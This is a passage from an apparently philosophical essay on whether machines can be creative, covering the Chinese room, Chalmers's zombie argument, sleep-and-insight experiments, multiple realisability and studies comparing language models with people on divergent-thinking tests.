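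The best-known response is the *systems reply*, according to which Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes he makes as he works, understands Chinese. In the same way, you understand English although none of your nerve cells does. The system would then be the poem's author.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

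Something in Searle might still understand Chinese even if he did not. His brain would be running two sets of processes, one that understands English and one that answers questions in Chinese, and he could report only on the first. His ignorance of Chinese would therefore be little evidence about what the second set understands. Our intuitions are also hard to trust because the task is so large. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word. At one multiplication per second, without sleep, Searle would need more than 3,000 years to produce the first word of the poem.

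So the argument shows that good answers don't prove understanding, since the room may have none. But it doesn't show that no program could produce understanding.

Helliwell suggests that skill may be enough for creativity, without understanding. A great actor may be unable to explain how she acts, and great athletes do not always make good coaches. But an actor who cannot explain her technique usually still understands the play. The examples show only that people can be creative without understanding how they do what they do. They may still need to understand what their work is about.

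### Human goals and programmed objectives

Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that machines also lack human-like goals. Xie explains that a programmed objective comes from a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, while human goals belong to a life lived in a particular situation.

Dreyfus thought that people often find out what they want only when they get it. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her. Once he loves her, he needs her, and he has discovered something about himself. An artist may find out what she was trying to paint only by painting it. A program with a fixed utility function can discover a better way to get a high score, but it can't discover a goal other than a high score.

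In 1994, Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. Some of the winners were tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over, without walking at all. These designs were new and rather ingenious, but it was Sims and his readers, not the evolutionary process, who could understand that falling over was a way around the task.

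The contrast is less sharp than Dreyfus thought. People often work towards fixed objectives, such as a thirty-second jingle for a client. Developers now often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, so nobody has to write down in advance what makes an answer good. But Dreyfus could reply that these models still have nothing at stake. The philosopher John Haugeland similarly complained that computers don't "give a damn".

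If creativity requires caring about something, it can't require caring about the work for its own sake. The engineer Paul MacCready said he had worked on human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts, and that motive didn't make his prize-winning 1977 aircraft any less creative. Experiments on rewards have had mixed results. In one, children made less creative drawings when offered a prize, but in another, psychology students thought of more creative story titles when offered money. MacCready still cared about his debts, whereas AlphaGo, as far as anyone can tell, didn't care about anything.

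### Three positions on machines

In 2023 the psychologist Mark Runco proposed adding authenticity and intentionality to the standard definition of creativity. In his view, AI output lacks both, even when it is original and effective, so we should call it "artificial creativity". According to Fernandez, Runco considers a work intentional if the creator makes it for its own sake, and authentic if it expresses the creator's emotions.

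Fernandez grants that present machines have neither, but objects that Runco changes the definition to keep machines out and gives no reason for excluding them. The criticism is fair, and the new definition also seems to exclude some people, since MacCready's motive was money and a mathematician's proof may express no emotion.

Fernandez cautiously concludes that machines might be creative without being agents. Fernandez argues that machines are not agents in any strong sense, because they do not act for reasons and have no self to express, but that nobody has established that creativity requires such an agent.

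Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, goes further and defines machine creativity by what machines do, without assuming that they are conscious, are persons or have intentions as people do. A machine counts as creative to the extent that it meets ten requirements. These include representing its surroundings, finding something wrong or missing there, acting on it, observing what happens, and revising both its knowledge and its view of what matters. Instead of intention, Zeng requires only goal-directed action that is sensitive to its consequences.

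These requirements are still demanding. In Zeng's view, a machine that only does what people explicitly ask remains mainly a tool, because it doesn't find problems for itself. People chose the hundreds of mathematical problems that the model solved for OpenAI, which would seem to count against it, but work on an assigned problem can still be creative. Pope Julius II assigned the Sistine Chapel ceiling to Michelangelo, who didn't want the job, and people don't generally consider the ceiling less creative for that. Michelangelo found many smaller problems to solve within the commission, and a long proof contains smaller problems too.

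Zeng also requires a creative machine to respect ethical and social values and to live well alongside people. These are good things to want from a machine, but they are not conditions of creativity. We would call a forger's new technique creative even though forgery is wrong.

### Agents made of matter

None of the requirements for an agent refers to anything non-physical. Thermostats have goals in the weakest sense, and AlphaGo evaluated moves. A physicalist can also hold that people have intentions and deserve credit for what their brains do. Caring may depend on having a body that can be hungry or injured, which would make it harder for a computer to care, but that obstacle would be physical.

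Searle also rejected dualism. He thought that brains produce understanding through biological processes, much as stomachs digest food, and he wrote that "only a machine could think", counting brains as machines. He accused his opponents of a leftover dualism because they thought the mind was a program and that it didn't matter what ran it.

So a physicalist can accept the agency condition in its strongest form and deny that AlphaGo was creative. Tim Crane, who supervised Fernandez's thesis, pointed out that even someone who thinks human creativity is a kind of computation can do this. They could hold that all creative thinking is computation, but that computation counts as creative only when an agent does it, and that today's computers are not agents.

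Fernandez finds it odd to give a person credit for a computation inside them that they don't control. But we praise a sprinter for her speed, although she doesn't control the chemistry of her muscles.

A physicalist who denies that a machine is creative has to say what the machine lacks, and engineers might one day build a machine that has it. A dualist who wants to rule out creativity in every possible machine needs the further premise that no physical thing could be an agent. The example of snowflakes doesn't support that premise, because many physical things are nothing like snowflakes.

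## Whether creativity needs conscious experience

A machine might lack conscious experience. A composer who cares about her music presumably feels something when it goes well, but a machine might write the same notes and feel nothing. If creativity requires feelings, a physical explanation of creativity has to explain them too, and many philosophers doubt that any physical explanation can.

### The hard problem

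In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" one. The easy problems concern what a mind does, such as telling one sound from another, paying attention, controlling behaviour and reporting its own states. We can explain any of these abilities by finding a mechanism that performs it. He calls these problems easy because we know what sort of answer to look for, though he expects working out the details to take a century or two.

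The *hard problem* is to explain why there is any experience at all. When a composer imagines a clarinet playing middle C, her brain retrieves and processes information about sounds, but there is also something it is like for her to imagine it. Chalmers contrasts this with genes. Someone who understood how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, but complained that nobody had explained how it was a gene, would be confused, because a gene is whatever does that job. But someone who knew how the brain recognises, remembers and describes a clarinet could still sensibly ask why it sounds like anything to us.

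Chalmers makes the same complaint about particular theories. Bernard Baars proposed that we are conscious of whatever information the brain broadcasts widely among its specialised systems. His theory might explain how a composer can hum a theme, write it down and talk about it, but it doesn't explain why she experiences the information her brain broadcasts.

### The zombie composer

Suppose a composer called Nora is writing a string quartet. She ends the slow movement on a major chord, finds it too sweet, crosses it out and gives the last notes to the viola alone.

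Imagine a world physically identical to ours, but with no experience in it. Nora's twin there has the same brain cells, firing in the same order. She also crosses out the major chord and tells a friend that it was too sweet, but no chord has ever sounded like anything to her. Philosophers call such a creature a *zombie*, though nobody could tell it from an ordinary person.

Chalmers uses zombies to argue against physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* sets out the heart of the argument, which we can apply to Nora's twin:

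1. We can conceive of the twin and her world.
2. Whatever we can conceive of is possible.
3. If physicalism is true, the twin's world is impossible, because the physical facts fix all the others.
4. So physicalism is false.

We can conceive of something, in this sense, if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Saul Kripke suggested a picture that helps explain the third premise, in which God creates all the physical things in our world. If physicalism is true, God is then finished, and Nora already has her experiences. If God still has to add them, they are something beyond the physical facts.

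Chalmers concludes that property dualism is true. He thinks zombies could not exist in our world, because he believes special laws connect brains with experience.

To support the first premise, Chalmers asks us to imagine tiny people replacing a person's brain cells and exchanging signals by phone. It seems an open question whether the whole system would be conscious. If we can conceive that it would not be, Chalmers asks, why should putting the brain cells back make a difference?

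### Physicalist replies

Daniel Dennett rejected the first premise. He thought people who claim to imagine zombies have not imagined them fully, because consciousness is "a huge complex of many different informational capacities". When Nora hears the chord as too sweet, she compares it with the chords before it, recalls other endings, winces and reaches for her pencil. The twin does all this too. On Dennett's view, we have described a conscious composer and then merely added that she isn't conscious. Chalmers would answer that the list leaves out how the chord sounds, and that describing the twin in more detail therefore won't settle the matter.

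Daniel Stoljar suggests that we may find zombies conceivable only because we don't know all the relevant physical facts. Similarly, someone who has learned little geometry may think she can conceive of a right-angled triangle that breaks Pythagoras's theorem.

A more popular reply is to accept the first premise and reject the second. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen. But water is H₂O, so water without hydrogen is impossible, although nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone. Experience might likewise be a brain process that we think about in two very different ways. Chalmers replies that people who imagined water without hydrogen were imagining something possible, a different liquid that looked and tasted like water. We can't redescribe the zombie this way, because anything that feels like an experience is one.

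Keith Frankish raises another problem for the second premise. He asks us to conceive of *anti-zombies*, duplicates of us whose physical make-up is enough by itself to make them conscious. If anti-zombies are possible, zombies are not, because zombies have the same physical make-up and so would be conscious too. So if we can conceive of both, the second premise is false. To keep the premise, Chalmers has to say that anti-zombies are inconceivable, and it is hard to see why they would be if zombies are conceivable.

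Philosophers remain divided over whether zombies are possible. The encyclopedia article *Philosophical zombie* cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2013, in which 36% thought zombies conceivable but impossible, 23% thought them possible and 16% thought them inconceivable.

Frankish defends *illusionism*, the view that experience as Chalmers describes it does not exist. Our brains represent their own states in a simplified way, which makes us believe that these states have special felt qualities. On this view, Nora is no different from her twin. Both react to the chord, and both are mistaken if they think anything more is going on. Instead of solving the hard problem, illusionists have to explain why nearly everyone thinks there is one.

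In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers finds illusionism unbelievable because he is surer that experience exists than of anything else. But his zombie twin would write the same book and express the same certainty. Chalmers replies that he is directly acquainted with his experiences, which gives him a justification the twin lacks. His position is consistent, but it won't persuade an illusionist, who expects people to feel directly acquainted with experiences whether or not they have any.

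### Is the twin creative?

Whether or not the twin is possible, we can use her to find out what we mean by "creative". She copied nobody and did not foresee how the movement would end, so she seems to meet Kronfeldner's conditions of originality and spontaneity. She tried an ending, rejected it and found a better one. She doesn't follow a routine any more than Nora does, although the word "zombie" suggests someone who acts mechanically.

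If the twin is creative, we can explain creativity without solving the hard problem. Psychologists who worked out how Nora's brain arrived at the viola ending would have explained what made her creative, even if they couldn't say why the major chord sounded like anything to her. But we would have to accept that the joy and frustration of composing, as feelings, are not part of what makes a person creative.

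The twin's audience are zombies too, so they clap and ask for an encore without enjoying the music. If music is valuable only because people enjoy it, her quartet has no value, and so it is not creative by the standard definition, which requires value. Someone who calls the twin creative can drop that requirement, as some philosophers do, or say that the quartet is good of its kind even if nobody enjoys it.

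If the twin is not creative, then to explain why Nora is creative, we would have to explain why she has experiences, which is the hard problem. We could still explain why she wrote each note without solving that problem, because the twin wrote the same notes for the same physical reasons.

Anyone who gives this answer must also accept that no test could distinguish a creative composer from an uncreative one. Even a perfect forgery of a banknote has a different history from a real one, so a detective might trace it to the forger's press. But Nora and her twin have the same physical history, down to the last brain cell. Accepting this consequence isn't contradictory, but it makes creativity much harder to detect than we usually suppose.

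It seems better to call the twin creative, because the usual evidence that Nora is creative also applies to her twin. But one philosopher has argued in detail for the opposite view.

### Nanay's experiential account

Nanay, in *An experiential account of creativity*, argues that creative processes have no distinctive mechanism in common. Some join old ideas and others change the rules, and each theory that picks out one mechanism has counterexamples. He thinks the same is probably true of being happy or in love. What creative processes share, on his account, is how we experience their results. As a first attempt at a definition, he suggests that the creative processes are exactly those that lead to an idea that

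- we experience as something we had not thought possible before,
- really is something we had not thought possible before, and
- we do not experience as something we learned from someone else.

Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanisation, which makes rubber tough and elastic, illustrates the definition. Goodyear is supposed to have dropped one substance after another into rubber, including cream cheese, until he tried sulphur. Nanay says Goodyear was being creative if he had run out of ideas and sulphur then occurred to him, but not if he had lined up everything in his laboratory and was working along the row, because he then already considered sulphur a possibility.

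The account also explains why creative ideas seem to happen to us. Just before we have such an idea, we don't think it possible, so it doesn't feel like our own doing. And it explains why hearing a friend's clever solution can feel much like finding it ourselves.

Nanay considers Billy, a weak student who finally solves a problem that the rest of the class solved long ago. Billy had not thought his solution possible, but few people would call him creative. Nanay replies that the definition may need more conditions, and that his main claim is only that a creative idea must feel like something the thinker had not thought possible.

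McCartney's "Yesterday" is a problem for that claim, because for about a month he suspected that he had heard the tune somewhere. Nanay could reply that a suspicion is not enough, and that McCartney never experienced the tune as something he *knew* he had learned. But suppose McCartney had woken up with a vivid false memory of his father playing it. He would have experienced the tune as someone else's, so by Nanay's definition the process that produced it would not have been creative. It seems more natural to say that McCartney had been creative without realising it.

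Nanay's account may not need experience. He explains the sense of newness by saying that a person comes up with a possibility she experiences as different from all those she considered earlier. Nora's twin also comes up with the viola ending after considering others, and her brain also registers it as new. We could therefore define a creative process as one that produces an option the person had not considered before and now treats as new. This definition covers both recombination and rule-breaking, as Nanay wants, without referring to how anything feels.

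Even if Nanay is right, creativity need not have a non-physical source. He says that neural processes cause our creative ideas, and that we count the process as creative because of the experience. A physicalist can accept this and add that the experience is a neural process too.

### Sleep and sudden insight

A physicalist can decline to say whether the twin is creative, arguing that no such person could exist. But experience might be a physical process that creative thinking needs. To find out, we have to study real people, who sometimes seem to make progress on a problem when they are not consciously thinking about it.

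Psychologists call a period away from a problem *incubation*. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* describes a major review which found that incubation helps, though how much depends on the problem, the length of the break and what people do during it. This doesn't prove that the mind goes on working unconsciously, since a break may simply help people forget a wrong approach.

Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, studied insight after a nap. Ninety people watched clouds of moving dots and learned which of two buttons to press for each. At first the right button depended only on the direction of movement. In the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, and people did little better than guessing. Then, without announcement, the colour of the dots also began to show which button was right. Anyone who noticed could answer easily,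 even in the hardest trials.

Soon after this change, everyone had 20 minutes to rest in a dark room while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers excluded 15 people who had discovered the colour rule before the rest and 7 whose recordings were poor. The other 68 went back to the task. The researchers counted someone as having had an insight if their accuracy on the hardest trials ended up above 85%:

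| State reached during the rest | People | Later found the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Light sleep only (stage N1) | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Deeper sleep (stage N2) | 28 | 24 (86%) |

Löwe and colleagues had expected light sleep to help most, but it didn't. They based their prediction on an earlier experiment by Célia Lacaux and colleagues, in which 83% of people who reached only light sleep discovered a hidden rule in a number puzzle, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who slept more deeply.

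They then compared deeper sleep with staying awake and found a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if sleep had no effect. This is weak evidence, because they had not planned the comparison and there were three pairs of groups to compare. A common correction for this would require a figure below about 1.7%. They also couldn't control who fell asleep, and people who sleep easily in a laboratory may differ from the rest in other ways.

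People found the rule after they woke up and returned to the task, so even if deeper sleep helps, it may have prepared them for the insight without producing it. The experiment also measured insight by a jump in accuracy, not by whether anyone had an "aha" feeling, so it can't show whether that feeling is essential.

Dreams might provide better evidence of unconscious creativity. In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (2026), Konkoly, Morris and colleagues gave 20 people puzzles, each with its own soundtrack, then played half of the soundtracks during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. According to Northwestern University's *Dream engineering can help solve puzzling questions* (2026), 12 of the 20 dreamed more about the puzzles whose sounds they heard. These 12 later solved 40% of those puzzles and 20% of the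 others. But the researchers singled out the 12 after seeing the results, so the finding needs repeating.

Other results are less encouraging. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* reports that REM sleep changed how people connected the ideas in a riddle but did not by itself make them more likely to solve it. A 2018 study, *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, found no benefit from sleep.

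Dreams are also experiences, even though we rarely control them. If McCartney dreamed his tune, he presumably heard it in the dream, so "Yesterday" is not an example of creativity without experience. But the dream may have come too late to contribute to the tune's creation. Mackenzie, in *Scientists infiltrated volunteers' dreams to boost their creative thinking*, notes that other brain activity during sleep may do the creative work, and that remembered dreams may be one of its results.

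These experiments provide some evidence that part of creative work happens outside awareness. They don't show that a person could do all of it that way, because every participant consciously studied the problem beforehand and was awake when answering.

### Judging by feel

Artists often say they are guided by how a work feels. Nora would say she crossed out the major chord because it felt too sweet. If feelings like this steer creative choices, conscious experience may seem to do something that no mechanism could.

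Nora's feeling made her notice that something was wrong and drew her attention to the last bar. It helped her compare the two endings, and she remembered it the next morning when she checked her decision. Chalmers calls functions of this kind easy to explain, and a functional state could perform them all. A state that responds to certain patterns of notes and makes a composer less likely to keep them could guide her just as well. The twin has such a state, which is why she crosses out the same chord.

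The subtlety of feelings doesn't rule this out, because a state can carry more detail than the person in it can put into words. Nora can hear that one ending is slightly sadder than another without being able to say why. Similarly, a violinist corrects her tuning by amounts she couldn't describe, and an electronic tuner can detect those differences too.

There is some evidence that people use information more freely when they are conscious of it. People with *blindsight* have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can often guess correctly where an object is. They rarely act on this information unless someone asks them to guess. A composer with a similar condition for sound might guess which of two endings was better but would probably never think of changing one. However, the brain damage affects how these people process information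 as well as what they experience, so we can't tell from blindsight whether the lack of experience itself limits what they do.

Whether the felt sweetness itself made Nora change the ending depends on what experience is:

| View | Could the twin exist? | Did the felt sweetness make Nora change the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is a physical process | No | Yes |
| Illusionism | Nora is already like her | No, but her functional reaction did |
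| Experience is non-physical and has no effects | Yes, under different laws of nature | No |
| Experience is non-physical and affects the brain | Perhaps, if physical causes could take over its work | Yes |

On the third view, epiphenomenalism, Nora's feelings cause nothing. Robert Kirk points out that comparing and remembering experiences are processes in which one change causes another, so her feelings would play no part when she compares how the two endings felt. Her brain would do all the comparing, and it is hard to see how the comparison could be about her feelings. Chalmers again answers that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, but he doesn't explain how acquaintance without any effects could help Nora choose an ending.

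On the fourth view, experience does guide creative work. Descartes held a version of this view. He seems to have thought that a human body without a mind might still walk or even sing, but only automatically. If he was right, Nora's twin would never have finished the quartet. But this view, like downward causation, requires gaps in the brain's physical causes, and nobody has found any.

### What a property dualist and a physicalist can agree on

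A property dualist can accept that physical causes are enough to explain what people do, and Chalmers does not dispute it. He and a physicalist can therefore accept the same account of how Nora came to write for the viola alone. They can also agree that nobody will ever meet her twin, because the physicalist thinks the twin is impossible and Chalmers thinks our laws of nature rule her out.

Property dualists' and physicalists' views about consciousness don't determine what they should say about creativity. A property dualist can call the twin creative, and so hold that creativity has a complete physical explanation even though consciousness does not. A physicalist can agree with Nanay that nothing is creative without experience. The two would still disagree about why the major chord sounded sweet to Nora, and perhaps about whether its sweetness was part of why she crossed it out.

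## Whether machines can be creative in the same sense

If human creativity is a physical process, it may seem obvious that a machine could be creative in the same sense. But the inference takes more than physicalism:

1. The processes that give people creative ideas are wholly physical.
2. What makes these processes creative is their functional organisation, not their material.
3. A machine can have that organisation.
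4. So a machine can be creative in the same sense as a person.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. Physicalism still matters because it removes a reason to doubt that a machine could have the right organisation. If people relied partly on a soul to compose, a machine might always lack that part of the process.

### What emergence adds

Weak emergence supports the premise that creativity is physical, because it allows new ideas to arise from the brain's physical processes alone. It doesn't support the other two premises.

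Digestion arises from chemical reactions, none of which is digestion by itself. The material matters because digesting means doing something to food, so a computer that simulates a stomach in perfect detail will never digest anything. A glider in the Game of Life is only a certain pattern, so it is as much a glider on graph paper as on a screen. If we know only that creativity is emergent, we can't tell which of these it resembles.

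We also can't tell which machines have the right organisation. Hurricanes emerge from moving air and water vapour, but not in a bathroom.

### Does the material matter?

The usual reason for thinking that material doesn't matter is multiple realisability. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus may well feel pain, though its nervous system is very unlike ours. If it does, pain can't simply be a particular state of the human brain. Inventive problem-solving may not depend on one kind of brain either. New Caledonian crows can solve puzzles that require several tools in sequence, although their forebrains lack the six-layered cortex found in mammals.

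These examples show that the layout of a brain can vary, but not that a brain could be made of anything, because crows, octopuses and people all think with nerve cells.

Suppose surgeons replace a songwriter's nerve cells one at a time with electronic parts, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old cell did. She notices nothing and finishes the song she was working on. She relies on copying and routine no more than she would have with her old brain. It would be strange to call the last verse less creative than the first just because her brain was electronic by the time she wrote it.

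Many small changes can add up to a large one. If you pull out a man's hairs one at a time, he will end up bald even though no single hair made the difference. But we can see what the bald man has lost, and a critic who raises this objection would have to say what the songwriter has lost. The most plausible answer is conscious experience, which matters here only if creativity requires it.

Another objection is that the surgery is impossible. Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) introduces the work of Johannes Jaeger, who argues that we could not seamlessly replace ourselves with machine parts. Nerve cells repair themselves, grow new connections and respond to hormones, so a part that did everything a nerve cell does might have to be very similar to a living cell. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could have the brain's organisation, but it doesn't show that the material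 would matter if a machine did have it.

Composing seems more like adding than like digestion, which is what Searle compared thinking with. A simulated stomach produces no nutrients, but a computer that simulates someone doing a sum gets a real answer. A computer that simulated someone writing a tune would likewise produce a real tune.

### How detailed must the match be?

Whether a machine can share our functional organisation depends on how much detail we include. At a coarse level, a creative person produces ideas, judges them, keeps some and changes others. AlphaGo did something like this with Go moves. At a very fine level, the organisation includes the timing and strength of signals at roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and no existing machine comes close to reproducing these.

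The inference from shared organisation to shared creativity fails if we change the level of organisation halfway through. An exact copy of every causal role in a composer's brain would very probably be creative, but nobody can build one. Machines can already produce variants and keep some of them, but it is less clear that this coarse organisation is enough for creativity, since natural selection does the same. Someone who thinks that machines can be creative in the same sense has to find a single level of organisation that is enough for creativity and that a machine can have.

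That level can't be the finest one. McCartney's brain and Emily Brontë's differed in billions of details, and both of them were creative.

Hertzmann, in *What is Creativity?*, compares AI systems to helicopters. A helicopter can hover like a hummingbird, but it is a poor model of how a hummingbird works. In Hertzmann's view, AI systems similarly imitate what creative people produce by almost entirely different means. But the helicopter does hover, because hovering only means staying in one place in the air. If "creative" also describes only a result, a different mechanism doesn't prevent a machine from being creative, but if it describes how the result is produced, as "flap" describes how a bird flies, the machine has to work more like we do.

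### Is the brain too complex?

Aru (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the internal processes of creativity*, argues that human and artificial creativity involve different internal processes, because the brain is far more complex than any present or near-future AI system. Aru gives three main differences:

- *Loops*: activity in the brain keeps returning to areas it has already passed through, which may help people combine information and refine ideas. In a language model, information passes in one direction through a stack of layers.
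- *Several learning systems*: the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, help us learn skills such as handling a paintbrush. The hippocampus helps us remember the past and imagine the future. Each learns in its own way, whereas a language model has much the same structure throughout.
- *Complex cells*: a nerve cell contains a vast number of interacting molecules, while an artificial neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a simple formula.

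The difference between the loops in brains and machines is smaller than it looks. A language model takes everything it has written so far as input each time it produces a word, which happens hundreds of times in a short story. Programs that draft, test and revise have larger loops. These loops may do the job that Aru thinks the brain's loops do, even though they are not the same.

The point about learning systems is stronger. Aru accepts that future AI systems may copy more of the brain's design, but says this will be hard because we don't yet know exactly how the brain produces creativity.

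The complexity of cells matters least. Aru concedes that processes inside cells may not contribute directly to creative thinking. Liver cells are also enormously complex, so the complexity of cells can't by itself explain creativity.

Aru is therefore right that the processes differ in detail, but has not shown that the differences matter to creativity. To show that they do, researchers would have to find something in the brain that people need in order to be creative, and then show that nothing in the machine plays the same role.

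*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) measured how closely activity inside language models resembled activity in people's brains during a creative task. While the models were reading the prompt, the resemblance was stronger for larger models and for those that did better at the task. This relationship weakened once the models began to generate answers, the stage most relevant to whether they create as people do.

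### New uses for an engine block

A more ambitious argument is that no algorithm could ever have the right organisation. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from the way people improvise. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and someone who has no nutcracker can break a coconut on the corner of an engine block. Their argument is roughly this:

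1. Organisms can find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, and we can't deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce what follows from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. So no algorithm can find new uses as organisms do.

They imagine a robot whose only tool for opening a coconut is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and notice that it is hard and sharp. It might also notice that the block can move to the left, and it could not tell which discovery was useful. If opening the coconut took several steps, with no sign of progress until the last, the robot could succeed only by luck.

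This describes well why blind search often fails. But a robot needs general facts rather than a list of uses. The fact that hard edges break brittle shells, for example, applies to countless objects. Roli and colleagues accept that an algorithm could work out the answer from facts like these, but say that the use would then already have been in its program, so finding it would not be a real discovery. By that standard, a person who reasons in the same way hasn't discovered anything either.

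The fact that nobody can list all the uses also doesn't mean that a program can't find one. Nobody can list all the proofs in arithmetic, because there are infinitely many, but programs find new ones. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make it hard to maintain Roli and colleagues' claim that mathematical insight is not algorithmic.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes an experiment that comes close to a counterexample. A team at the University of Sussex used a *genetic algorithm*, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the best results, to evolve electronic circuits that would produce a regular oscillating signal. They tested real circuits, not simulated ones. One of the winners was a primitive radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The printed circuit board acted as an aerial, a possibility nobody had written into the program.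 The circuit worked partly because of the order in which the team had set some switches and because someone had left a soldering iron plugged in nearby.

Roli and colleagues could reply that the researchers chose the goal and that the algorithm did not know it had found a radio. Both points are true, but they shift the argument from whether machines can find new uses for things to whether they have goals of their own.

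They do have an account of goals, which is that an organism constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, so some things are good or bad for it and it can want or avoid them. They describe this as a kind of "functional organization", so they don't claim that material is what matters. They deny that an algorithm can be organised this way but allow that a robot built from living cells might be.

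They also write that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, while an organism's actions depend partly on its own history. The forum post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model has a history too, in what it learned from training and in the text it has just read. This is a fair reply about memory, but a language model does not have to act to stay in existence. If having goals requires that need, a language model has no goals.

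### Comparing people and language models

The alternate uses task asks for exactly what Roli and colleagues think algorithms cannot find, so it is worth looking at how language models do on it. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. For the statistics, they used seven models from seven different developers. Besides alternate uses, they used two tests of word association:

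- *Forward Flow* gives a starting word, such as "candle", and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each of them the next that comes to mind.
- The *Divergent Association Task* asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible.

They scored originality by semantic distance. They also measured variety, which is the average distance between the answers of two different people or two different models:

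| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Effect size | Variety: models | Variety: people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.52 | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.77 | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If both sets of scores formed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen model score would beat a randomly chosen human score about 53% of the time at an effect size of 0.1, and about 71% of the time at 0.77. The models' lead on alternate uses was therefore tiny, and people did better on Forward Flow.

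Other studies differ on the size of the gap, and even on who is ahead. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) lists an earlier comparison in which the difference between AI and people accounted for 51% of the variation in scores on alternate uses and 16% on the Divergent Association Task, with AI ahead. For groups of equal size, these figures correspond to effect sizes of about 2 and 0.9. The effect on the Divergent Association Task is close to Wenger and Kenett's result for that task, but the effect on alternate uses is about twenty times theirs.

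*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the findings contradictory and suggests that differences in method are a likely reason. Instructions are one such difference. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier study in which chatbots had done well at thinking of alternate uses for objects. AI again had the higher average. AI's best answers also beat people's best answers under the original conditions, but the difference was not significant once people had more time and clearer instructions.

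The most creative people seem to do better than language models. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people. According to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, models like GPT-4 scored above the average person but well below highly creative people. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* also found that people did better at the top end, but it found no average advantage for machines.

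Increasing model size alone may not close the gap. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gave the Divergent Association Task 700 times to each of 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Increases in size brought smaller and smaller gains.

Many of the models in these studies were already old by late 2026, so the exact scores matter less than what such tests can show. The tests measure what a person or machine produces. A program that picked ten nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well on the Divergent Association Task, though nobody would call it creative. Someone who scores badly still has a human brain, with whatever organisation makes human creativity possible. Scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a machine has that organisation.

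### Many models, similar answers

Wenger and Kenett's most striking result is that the models' answers were much more alike than people's. If we again assume a bell curve, two people's lists of uses would differ more than two models' lists about 94% of the time.

The researchers tried several ways to eliminate this difference. When they compared only one-word answers, to rule out shared habits of phrasing, the models' variety rose to 0.708, but people's rose to 0.850. They also told the models to be bold and original and promised them $200 for the highest score. This raised the models' variety on the alternate uses task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure of 0.738. Five models from a single developer were about as varied as models from different developers.

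Models can match people in originality and still closely resemble one another because semantic distance measures how far an answer is from the object, not how many others gave it. If every model suggested using a fork as a tiny rake, each would get the same originality score as if it were the only one to suggest it. If we scored answers by how rare they were, as Shofty and colleagues did, this answer might score well among people and badly among models.

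Neuroscience News reports the view that language models may never reach human-level creativity because they lack bodies, intentions and personal experiences. The results don't show this, though it could be true. The models learned from much of the same text, which may be why their answers are alike. If so, training them on very different texts should make their answers differ more, even though they would still have no bodies.

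Applied to models, Kronfeldner's criterion is whether a model's answer depends on one it could have copied. Two models that give the same answer may both have copied it from their training text, or both may have worked it out from similar knowledge. We would have to look inside the models or search the text to find out which.

### Has a machine changed the rules?

Many people consider transformational creativity the real test. Boden counts Kekulé's ring as an example because giving up open chains led him to a new area of chemistry. She argues that a program may contain rules for changing its other rules, in response to the objection that no program could be creative in this way because it can't go beyond its own rules.

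In 1991 Karl Sims wrote a program that made random changes to its own image-making rules. It showed twelve images at a time, and a person chose which to breed from. The program could join two sets of rules or put one inside another, so an image might look nothing like its parents. But it could never keep to a style long enough to explore it. The sculptor William Latham's program allowed only small changes. Its images surprised him but remained recognisably in his own style.

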